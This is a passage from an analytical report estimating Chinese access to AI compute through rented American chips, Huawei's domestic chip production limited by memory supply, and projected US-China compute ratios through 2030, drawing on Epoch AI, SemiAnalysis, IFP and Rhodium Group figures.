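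King adds up the rentals reported by journalists and companies and gets about 670,000 H100e, equal to roughly 18 contracts of that size. ChinaTalk, which assigned a range of possible sizes to each known cluster, has a higher median of about 1.03 million. The biggest unknown is the site in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance runs with the American cloud company Oracle. ChinaTalk also included a multiplier for unreported clusters, which is missing from King's lower figure.

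King's upper bound is 9 million H100e, more than 13 times the lower bound. It starts from the roughly 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out compute leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what cloud providers have set aside for the leading American developers leaves about 11 million, and a review of Nvidia's smaller customers reduces the total to about 9 million.

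This upper bound is all the compute available for anyone to rent, so Chinese companies could reach it only if no other commercial customer rented any. King considers 670,000 more likely if the reports are accurate. The bound is so high because cloud providers do not disclose how much they rent to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers, and none would say.

Even one million may be too low for late 2026. Grunewald, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected the largest cluster that Oracle and ByteDance share in Southeast Asia to reach perhaps 250,000 B300e, or about 625,000 H100e, by the summer. That site alone would then provide nearly as much compute as King's lower estimate.

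### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau, or other countries under a US arms embargo.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 H100s or 220 B300s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 unlinked data centers to rent a million H100e below the threshold, so splitting up their orders could not replace the compute they have now.

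The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. An operator that starts renting to Chinese companies above the threshold needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Separately, the rule requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because they might be diverted. American companies are exempt from this second requirement if the exporters report the shipments.

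How much renting will end depends mainly on how officials use their discretion. They will review license applications case by case, and the rule's summary states no presumption of approval or denial. Existing operators that carry on without a license "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat only to companies that plan to keep buying Nvidia chips. Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, so some operators may challenge them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years, so both they and the operators have a reason to look for exceptions.

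The text already exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts or products that people see online, from the license requirement. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has an obvious use for such systems. The same chips can also train language models, and an outsider would find it hard to tell from the hardware which use ByteDance was making of them.

Data centers inside the United States also appear to fall outside the new requirement, because it applies to exports and transfers abroad. ChinaTalk's estimate of remote access includes some compute in American data centers, though Southeast Asia accounts for the largest share.

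Chinese models can also run on American chips without any Chinese company renting them. At least 16 providers based outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, 2026). This helps DeepSeek reach foreign users while using its own chips for other work. None of the estimates of China's compute include the compute these providers use to run Chinese models, and it would be hard to include because the providers decide which models to run.

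### What the changes mean for 2027

IFP published the most detailed projection for 2027 in October 2026, shortly before these changes. It expected the compute available to China to rise from 4.6 million H100e to 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with about 65% of it on US-designed chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Remote access would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100e, providing over 40% of the increase.

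Part of this is now in doubt. At a 65% share, US-designed chips would provide about 5.7 million H100e. Subtracting the 2.8 million abroad leaves 2.9 million inside China, compared with about 1.1 million at the end of 2025 (ChinaTalk's count of legal imports plus Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling). China would therefore have to import or smuggle another 1.8 million H100e in two years. Smuggling at Epoch AI's estimated 2025 rate of about 480,000 H100e a year would supply a little over half of that. Most of the rest would have to come from legal sales, which Nvidia has halted.

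If the halt lasts and the new rule ends renting, China would have about 5.3 million H100e at the end of 2027 instead of 8.8 million. That is close to a worst case for China, since officials may grant some licenses, and losing the legal channels would make smuggling more profitable. The *Financial Times* found that at least $1 billion in chips reached Chinese buyers during the three months in 2025 when the H20 was off the market.

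## How much AI compute can China produce itself by 2030?

Huawei, which designs most of China's AI chips, will produce about 880,000 H100e in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. More than 40% of Huawei's production depends on foreign memory. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of what Nvidia will probably make that year. In an optimistic case, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030.

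All of these estimates come from a model Epoch AI published in September 2026. Later reports suggest that Chinese HBM production is starting more slowly than Epoch AI assumed.

### From memory wafers to H100e

Epoch AI starts with memory because it expects HBM to limit Huawei's production through 2028. The calculation has five steps:

1. Count the wafers, which are the silicon discs on which factories print many dies at once. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and that this will rise to 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI adds a tenth for the smaller XMC.
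2. Adjust for timing. Epoch AI treats these figures as year-end rates and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing an AI chip.
3. Multiply by the yield, the share of output that works, to get usable HBM. Factories lose some when they make the memory stacks and more when they join the stacks to logic dies.
4. Take Huawei's share, which Epoch AI puts at 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, plus all of XMC's.
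5. Divide by the memory in each chip to get a number of chips, then convert the chips to H100e.

At its year-end rate, CXMT would make 360,000 HBM wafers a year, but after adjusting for timing, only about 90,000 count toward chips finished in 2026. Huawei's share of these, plus XMC's output, comes to about 77,000 wafers. Epoch AI's median estimate is that this is enough for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version of Huawei's current chip that uses HBM. Each chip uses 32 memory dies, in four stacks of eight, which implies that only about 100 of the several hundred dies that fit on a wafer end up in finished chips.

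Each of these chips is equivalent to about half an H100, so together they provide about 120,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, nearly 200 times as much.

Even 240,000 may be too high an estimate of Huawei's 950DT output. That many chips would need almost a million stacks of HBM, and in late November no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026), although Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. CXMT had already made small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200, but expected to begin limited production only around the end of the year, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites an October Reuters report that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's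 HBM3E works, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. So either Huawei is making fewer 950DTs or it has a supplier that outsiders have not identified.

### What Huawei's 2026 chips are made of

Only a small part of Huawei's 2026 production uses Chinese HBM. The table shows Epoch AI's median estimate of the mix. The last column counts each 950 as 0.51 H100e and each 910C as 0.8.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
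|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM stockpiled from Samsung | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

About a third of the chips use foreign HBM, and these chips provide 43% of the compute. Most of the foreign HBM comes from a stockpile that Chinese companies built before US controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis article, that Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks directly to China, including 7 million in the month between the controls' announcement and enforcement.

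Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of 430,000 910C chips is fairly uncertain. The stockpile would support about 280,000 chips, and the other 150,000 rest on the assumption that smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggling from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls the result speculative.

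Some of the 910Cs may contain foreign logic dies too. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and in September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected it to use them up within nine months.

Huawei gets around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with its 950PR chip. Epoch AI thinks the chip uses memory similar to the kind in phones, partly because a purported image of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The 950PR's memory bandwidth is 1.6 TB/s, compared with 4 TB/s for the 950DT, so Huawei aims the chip at processing users' prompts, which depends less on bandwidth than generating answers does.

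Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips Huawei can make with only Chinese HBM exclude the 950PR. With the 950PR included, Huawei could make about 990,000 chips with Chinese memory in 2026, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, or 2% of Nvidia's output. This is a better estimate of what China can make itself if the 950PR's memory really is Chinese.

Huawei's output may barely grow in 2027. If CXMT's wafer starts rise steadily between SemiAnalysis's year-end figures, Huawei will get about four times as much Chinese HBM in 2027 as in 2026. At the same yield and in the same kind of chip, that memory would be enough for chips equal to nearly 500,000 H100e. Adding another 750,000 950PRs would bring the total to almost 880,000 H100e, the same as in 2026. To grow faster, Huawei would need better yields, more smuggled memory or more chips without HBM.

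### Why spare logic capacity does not help

SMIC, which makes the logic dies for Huawei's Ascend chips, seems to have much more capacity than those chips need. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In their baseline forecast, Ascend chips use at most 20,000 wafers a month. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only 250,000 to 300,000 with CXMT's HBM.

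Every finished AI chip needs both logic dies and HBM, and SMIC cannot simply switch a logic line to making HBM. If SMIC made more logic dies than there is HBM to match, the extra dies would sit in storage, so it does better to use that capacity for phone chips and other products.

Epoch AI's figures suggest that spare capacity is large. In one example, Epoch assumes that 70% of 137-square-millimeter phone chips work. At the same defect density, about 18% of the 910C's large logic dies would work, compared with 35% of the 950's smaller ones, which is probably why Huawei shrank them. A wafer holds roughly 150 of the smaller dies, of which about 50 would work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. The 1.07 million 950s in the table would then take about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6% of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity.

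Some analysts think logic is scarcer than this. Fifteen Chinese chip designers are competing for SMIC's limited 7 nm-class capacity (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter and raised its prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). In November, the company said the AI chip supply chain would remain tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*).

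The utilization figure is weak evidence because it covers all of SMIC, which makes many kinds of chips. According to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, demand grew faster than SMIC expected for AI-related products including specialty memory and controller chips. But Liang and Li could be right about the smaller designers even if Huawei has all the wafers it needs, since SMIC may well serve its most important customer first.

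The smaller designers are also short of memory. Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, like Huawei, raised their prices by 20% to 50% in September when memory costs rose. The smaller designers use the same Chinese HBM as Huawei, so some of their growth reduces the number of chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI assumes that other designers will get 35% of CXMT's HBM in 2028. If they got as much compute from each gigabyte as Huawei does, China's total from domestic HBM would be about 1.5 million H100e instead of 1 million.

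### Why the limit moves from memory to chips

Epoch AI expects memory to account for a smaller share of Huawei's disadvantage by 2028, and chip performance for a larger share. The table shows how many times larger Nvidia's figure is than Huawei's when Huawei uses only Chinese HBM.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
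| Total compute | About 200× | About 100× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

The total compute gap is the product of the first two rows. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM shrinks because CXMT starts more wafers and a larger share of its memory works. But Nvidia's chips do more and more arithmetic per gigabyte. Huawei's Ascend 960 was due to have 4 PFLOPS of 4-bit speed and 288 GB of memory, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's main chip of 2028, the Rubin Ultra, to have about 38 PFLOPS and 256 GB.

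The estimate of Nvidia's lead in total compute depends heavily on how much memory the Rubin Ultra is assumed to have. Early reports gave it 1 TB, but more recent ones suggest that Nvidia is considering as little as 192 GB because memory is expensive and scarce. With 1 TB in each chip, Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many chips from the same memory supply, and its lead would be much smaller. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, however, Nvidia produces more than 20 times as much compute as Huawei.

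Smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could help Huawei more than better Chinese yields would. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, Epoch AI estimates that it would make about 11 million H100e. That much HBM would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

Huawei could also put less memory in each chip, as Nvidia may do. Each gigabyte would then support more arithmetic, but Huawei would need more logic dies, and SMIC's capacity could become the limit.

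### Huawei's roadmap and stacked logic

SMIC's best process in mass production packs 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, which Huawei will probably use for the Ascend 970, to be only 20% denser. But in its 2025 roadmap, Huawei planned for the 970 to run four times as fast as the 950. Most of that improvement would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, both of which increase the risk of defects.

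Huawei has since moved its schedule forward. In 2025 it planned to release the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028 (Caixin Global, 2025). It now plans two versions of the 960, the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). The 960PR will also have twice the 4-bit performance that observers expected, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* (Shilov, 2026).

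Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia through 2030, even after accounting for Huawei's new roadmap. They estimate that the roadmap targets a sevenfold improvement over two generations. Part of that improvement comes from designing the chips for lower-precision arithmetic, so it will be smaller when measured in H100e.

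An earlier launch would not necessarily increase Huawei's total output either. On the 2025 specifications, the 960 is twice as fast as the 950DT but has three times as much memory as the 96 GB version that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026. While HBM is scarce, switching from that version to the 960 would therefore reduce the compute Huawei gets from its HBM supply by a third. Huawei admitted when it announced the new dates that supply cannot keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

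A 960PR without HBM would avoid this problem. Huawei's original roadmap had only one 960, with memory far too fast to be ordinary memory, and Epoch AI saw no sign that Huawei planned more chips like the 950PR. Huawei later split the 960 into two versions, which makes another such chip more likely. If the 960PR does use ordinary memory, an estimate based only on Chinese HBM will leave out a large part of Huawei's production in 2027 and 2028.

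In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers can hold up to twice as many transistors in the same area, and signals can take short vertical paths instead of long horizontal ones. Huawei has started with phone chips and reports that its first stacked chip, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimeter than its predecessor. By 2031 it aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process using layers made on much older technology.

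AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. In Epoch AI's example, about half of all stacks of two phone dies would work, compared with about 1% of stacks of two 800-square-millimeter AI dies, not counting bonding failures. AI chips are also much harder to cool, because they draw hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip.

China has a strong packaging industry to support die stacking, and US export controls do not cover most of the bonding tools. But Huawei's first stacked Ascend chip is not due until 2030, and Nvidia is expected to stack denser dies in 2028, so stacking is unlikely to close much of the gap before the end of the decade.

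### Chinese lithography machines

Even an AI chip with Chinese design, logic and memory depends on foreign machines. SMIC prints its advanced chips with immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, in which light passes through a layer of water to form finer patterns. ASML dominates the market for immersion DUV machines.

China began producing its own immersion DUV lithography machines in 2026. A state-backed company in Shanghai is making them and plans to deliver the first ones in 2026 to the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), which cites a report in The Information. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a move toward limited commercial deployment.

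China still makes only about five lithography machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James 2026). A factory also needs these machines to run reliably and align repeated exposures precisely, and there is no public evidence yet that China's can do so at 7 nm. China is much stronger in tools that etch patterns and deposit thin layers of material, where its companies now outsell the American toolmaker KLA.

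EUV machines are further off. A Chinese prototype exists but has made no chips. In October a Shanghai startup showed a 15-watt EUV light source, far less powerful than commercial machines need, and claimed that 90% of it was made in China. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the light source three to five years from mass production, which would be between late 2029 and late 2031. The light source is only one part of a lithography machine. Jo (2026) is similarly cautious in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

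Chinese-made DUV machines would bring China closer to self-sufficiency, because SMIC could keep making its present chips without ASML. They would bring it little closer to parity, because the chips would be no better. To match Nvidia's chips, Chinese companies would probably need EUV machines or a very successful version of stacked logic.

### How good have the forecasts been?

People have tended to underestimate how many chips Huawei would make. The table compares several forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates.

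| Source | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 (all of China) | None |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with CXMT's HBM only |
| McGuire, December 2025, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, December 2025, "very aggressive" case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

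McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, said that 800,000 chips in 2025 was double the highest public estimate. But Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had published almost the same number three months earlier. McGuire credited SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, which is close to what Patel and colleagues expected for 2026 if Huawei had only CXMT's HBM. McGuire may have mistaken their 2026 estimate for a 2025 one.

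Epoch AI's 800,000 is also an estimate, and it probably isn't independent of SemiAnalysis, whose data Epoch AI uses elsewhere in the model. Huawei's own statements provide a rough check. Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 systems built from 910Cs by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each was a full CloudMatrix system of 384 chips, they contained at least 384,000 chips. This is consistent with Epoch AI's figures of 610,000 910Cs made through 2025 and 430,000 more in 2026, but also with much lower production.

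The low forecasts were wrong mainly because Huawei found other sources of parts. The Commerce Department's figure may have reflected what Chinese factories could make, while Huawei was using logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung. Patel and colleagues thought that Huawei could not make even 1 million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory, and that these chips bring its output without foreign HBM to almost exactly 1 million.

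Forecasts of Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's have been more accurate. McGuire expected Huawei to make under 3% of Nvidia's compute in 2026 in the median case and about 4% in the aggressive one, and Epoch AI's estimate is just under 4%. Errors in the number of Huawei chips affect this share less because Nvidia's chips are many times faster.

Forecasts of Chinese factory capacity have risen quickly. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to process 490,000 memory wafers a month in 2030, while Epoch AI's figures, published a year later, imply about 1 million. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would produce immersion DUV lithography machines at commercial scale in the mid-2030s. News of the first production machines came a month later. The forecast may still prove right, because five machines a year is not commercial scale. But China reached production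 sooner than the forecast would have led most readers to expect.

### How fast could China grow by 2030?

Epoch AI's optimistic case assumes that Chinese companies will start 2 million memory wafers a month at the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times the HBM wafer starts at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make roughly 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12% to 18% of Epoch AI's median estimate for Nvidia's output in 2028. Some published estimates put China's memory capacity in 2030 at 1.4 million wafers a month, which would reduce Huawei's output to about 8 to 13 million H100e.

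The result is more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate for 2028 because China would start more than five times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2028, and Huawei would get about three times as much compute from each gigabyte of HBM. The gain in compute per gigabyte depends on the Ascend 980. Huawei had not published that chip's specifications, so Epoch AI assumed 16 PFLOPS at 4-bit precision and 384 GB of memory. Epoch AI calls this calculation much rougher than its others.

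It also leaves out the logic dies. At the yield and performance used above for the Ascend 950, with 20% more transistors in the same area, producing 12 to 18 million H100e would take roughly 65,000 to 100,000 SMIC wafers a month. That is about all the advanced capacity forecast for SMIC in 2027. SMIC could meet the demand by expanding and improving its yields, but logic dies would no longer be plentiful.

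China could plausibly do better still. CXMT's yields are so low that matching SK Hynix's would more than double the HBM it gets from each wafer. The government could tell memory makers to put AI ahead of phones and laptops, and Huawei is building its own factories. Better software would also help, since the 910C runs well below its rated speed. Industry observers quoted by Ma expect substantially greater breakthroughs over the next three years. Forecasters who dismissed such possibilities in 2025 were often wrong.

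But Epoch AI already assumes that yields will improve, and fixing the software would add only about a third to what each 910C can do. If memory makers used 60% of their wafers for HBM instead of 30%, Huawei's output would double to between 24 and 36 million H100e. That would take 130,000 to 200,000 logic wafers a month unless SMIC's yields or Huawei's designs improved. SMIC would need many more lithography machines, either from ASML or from Chinese suppliers, which now make about five a year. Even if SMIC succeeded, Huawei would make only about a quarter to a third as much compute in 2030 as Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

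## How large will the gap between the two countries be in 2030?

In published scenarios, the American lead in AI compute in 2030 is between 3 to 1 and 17 to 1. Its size depends mostly on how fast Chinese chip factories expand in 2029 and 2030, and on how much foreign compute Chinese companies can still get.

### From yearly output to stock

If a country's compute stock triples in a year, two thirds of it is less than a year old. If the stock doubles, half of it is new, and if it grows by 25%, a fifth is. In general, if the stock grows by a factor of g, 1 − 1/g of it is new.

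The ratio between two countries' stocks therefore moves toward the ratio between their yearly additions, and it moves faster when more of China's stock is new. Suppose the United States starts the year with 12 times China's stock and adds 35 times as much as China does. If China's stock grows by a third that year, a quarter of its year-end stock is new, and the American lead rises to about 18 to 1 (¾ × 12 + ¼ × 35).

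The table below carries this forward to 2030 on the following assumptions:

- At the end of 2026 the United States has 35 million H100e, the middle of the 27–43 million estimated earlier, and China has 3 million inside its borders.
- Nvidia's output grows from 23 million H100e in 2026 to 100 million in 2028, close to what Epoch AI expects, by way of 48 million in 2027. It then stays at 100 million.
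- The United States gets 72% of Nvidia's output, which is its share of the world's AI compute since 2022. Leaving out new chips from Google, Amazon and AMD makes the American figures cautious.
- China makes 1 million H100e in 2027 and 1.5 million in 2028. In the slow case its output then doubles each year, to 6 million in 2030. In the fast case it makes 5 million in 2029 and 15 million in 2030, the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range for Huawei.
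- China imports and smuggles no more chips, and nobody retires old ones.

| End of year | US stock, million H100e | China, slow case | US lead | China, fast case | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 35 | 3 | 12 to 1 | 3 | 12 to 1 |
| 2027 | 70 | 4 | 18 to 1 | 4 | 18 to 1 |
| 2028 | 142 | 5.5 | 26 to 1 | 5.5 | 26 to 1 |
| 2029 | 214 | 8.5 | 25 to 1 | 10.5 | 20 to 1 |
| 2030 | 286 | 14.5 | 20 to 1 | 25.5 | 11 to 1 |

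The US lead widens until 2028 because China adds so little compute, then narrows as Chinese output grows and Nvidia's does not. The ratio of total compute changes more slowly than the ratio of annual additions. In the fast case, the United States adds less than five times as much compute as China in 2030 but still has 11 times as much in total.

The starting figures have little effect on the gap in 2030. Using 27 or 43 million for the American stock changes the final ratios by only 3%. Earlier imports also matter less by then. McGuire warned that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would have doubled the compute inside China at the end of 2026, but they would make up only 11% to 17% of it at the end of 2030.

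New imports matter much more, because Nvidia's output is growing fast. In 2028, 1% of that output will equal everything Huawei can make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If 4% of Nvidia's chips reached China every year from 2027, China would have about 14 million more H100e in 2030. The American lead would then be 10 to 1 in the slow case and 7 to 1 in the fast case.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from April 2025, implied about 100 million H100e worldwide in December 2027. This roughly matches the 97 million implied by the table's 70 million for the United States. But the forecast projected that China would keep about 12% of the total, or 12 million H100e, which is three times the table's figure for China. Its figure is higher partly because it allowed for imports and smuggling.

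### Rhodium Group's scenarios

Rhodium Group estimated in December 2026 how two American policies would change the gap. Under a transactional policy, the Trump administration would let Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through the large American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, the government would restrict renting, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licenses. Rhodium's ratios compare the compute located in the United States with the compute Chinese companies can access.

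| US policy | US lead in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed remote access | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

With strict enforcement and slow growth in Chinese chipmaking, Chinese firms would have about 6% as much compute in 2030 as there is in the United States. Either fast growth in Chinese chipmaking or managed remote access would raise that to 20%, and both together would raise it to 33%. Each therefore adds compute equal to about 14% of the American stock, so by 2030 permission to rent American chips would matter about as much to China as the success of its own factories.

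Epoch AI's output ratios imply a wider gap. The ratio is about 100 to 1 in 2028 with only Chinese HBM, and 7 to 1 in the optimistic case for 2030, even if Nvidia's output stops growing in 2028. But these ratios compare two companies' annual output, while Rhodium Group compares accumulated stocks of compute and includes foreign chips in China's total.

The worked table converts Epoch AI's output figures into stocks, so it can be compared more fairly with Rhodium Group's estimates. The slow cases are close, at 20 to 1 in the table and 17 to 1 for Rhodium Group. The fast cases differ more, at 11 to 1 and 5 to 1 respectively. If the United States had 286 million H100e, China would need 57 million for the ratio to be 5 to 1, more than twice as much as in the table's fast case. Rhodium Group must therefore expect either much more Chinese production than in Epoch AI's optimistic case or a much smaller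 American buildout.

American policy is now closer to strict enforcement. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. But Chinese companies can still use data centers inside the United States.

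Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between its two scenarios is most likely. It expects the United States to commit to neither, because of fear of Chinese retaliation and the shifting influence of tech figures in the White House.

### An earlier forecast for 2026

In October 2025 the United States was considering whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a chip with half the B300's performance at about half its price. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated how much compute each country would acquire in 2026 under different export policies. Its ratios cover only that year's additions, so they are not comparable with Rhodium Group's.

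| Policy in 2026 | US lead in compute acquired |
|---|---|
| Export ban, no smuggling | 31 to 1 |
| Export ban, with 4% of US chips smuggled to China | 11 or 12 to 1 |
| B30A exports at Nvidia's pre-2022 share of sales to China | 4 to 1 or less |
| Unusually large exports by all US chip companies | China ahead by 1.1 to 1 |

IFP got the 31 by assuming that American companies would make 6.89 million B300e, that the United States would get three quarters of them, and that China would make 167,000 itself (0.75 × 6,890,000 ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31). Smuggling 4% of the American chips would give China another 276,000 B300e, more than its own production, and cut the lead by almost two thirds.

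The United States licensed the older H200 instead of the B30A, and smuggling continued, so 2026 has been closest to the forecast with smuggling. Three quarters of Nvidia's expected output is about 17 million H100e. China may have acquired about 1.6 million: 880,000 from Huawei, 480,000 from smuggling if it continued at its 2025 rate, and perhaps 200,000 from legal H200s. That gives a US-to-China ratio of about 11 to 1.

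The match is partly luck, because IFP made errors that offset each other. It counted one B300 as five Ascend 910Cs, but measured in H100e a B300 equals only about three, so IFP's unit favored American chips. IFP also underestimated both countries' output.

### What could slow the United States

In the worked table, the United States installs 72 million H100e a year from 2028, but it may not have enough electricity to run them. At the efficiency of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, that much compute would need 80 gigawatts of new power every year, which is not feasible.

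Newer chips will need much less power for the same amount of computing. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips have 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation. If that gain applied fully to 8-bit arithmetic, all the American chips the table shows being added between 2027 and 2030 would need about 52 gigawatts. With half the gain, they would need about 100 gigawatts.

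Either amount would be hard to supply. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States added only around 50 gigawatts of steady generating capacity between 2000 and 2023, and a forecast that AI data centers will use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. American power supply has grown faster since 2023, but a shortage of electricity could still delay the use of chips that Nvidia makes in 2029.

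*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report, also models how much a 100-megawatt AI data center would be worth in ten countries. The model adds up construction, chips, electricity, taxes and revenue over 12 years, plus the value remaining at the end. An American data center comes out at roughly $10 billion, and delay is the most expensive problem it can face:

| Change | Loss in value, $ million |
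|---|---|
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| Three-month delay | 178 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |

Delay is expensive because the data center would otherwise earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, and chips make up most of its cost wherever it is built. In the model, the United States ranks second, just behind the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another year of delay would drop it to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

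The model shows that the American lead could shrink faster when measured by where chips are located than when measured by who uses them. If American projects slowed down, companies would build more abroad, and American developers could still use those chips. Rhodium Group's ratio would fall because it leaves out American data centers in other countries. China is not one of the model's ten countries, and the model does not forecast anyone's total compute.

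Several causes of delay will be hard to fix by 2030. Connecting a new power source to the American grid took five years on average in 2023, up from less than two years in the early 2000s. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the main makers of gas turbines, is sold out through 2028. Developers can save a year or more by generating power on site, but this becomes difficult for data centers that need gigawatts.

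Local opposition is growing too. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the broadest of these efforts are unlikely to pass. So far developers have responded by building in friendlier states, but this gets harder as opposition spreads.

Finance could be a bigger problem than any of these. The largest American technology companies planned to spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, or 2% of US GDP, and that spending depends on what customers will pay. In the Carnegie model, 5% more revenue raises a data center's value by 8.5%, or about $850 million. A 5% shortfall would presumably cost about as much, which is more than a one-year delay would cost.

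Even with enough money and electricity, the supply of chips could fall short, for instance if Nvidia puts more of its scarce memory in each chip than Epoch AI assumes. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that supply-chain shortages, including of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, will slow the growth of the world's AI compute from 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times a year by 2031.

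If the United States added only 35 million H100e a year through 2030 for any of these reasons, its lead would be 12 to 1 in the slow Chinese case and 7 to 1 in the fast one.

### What could speed up China

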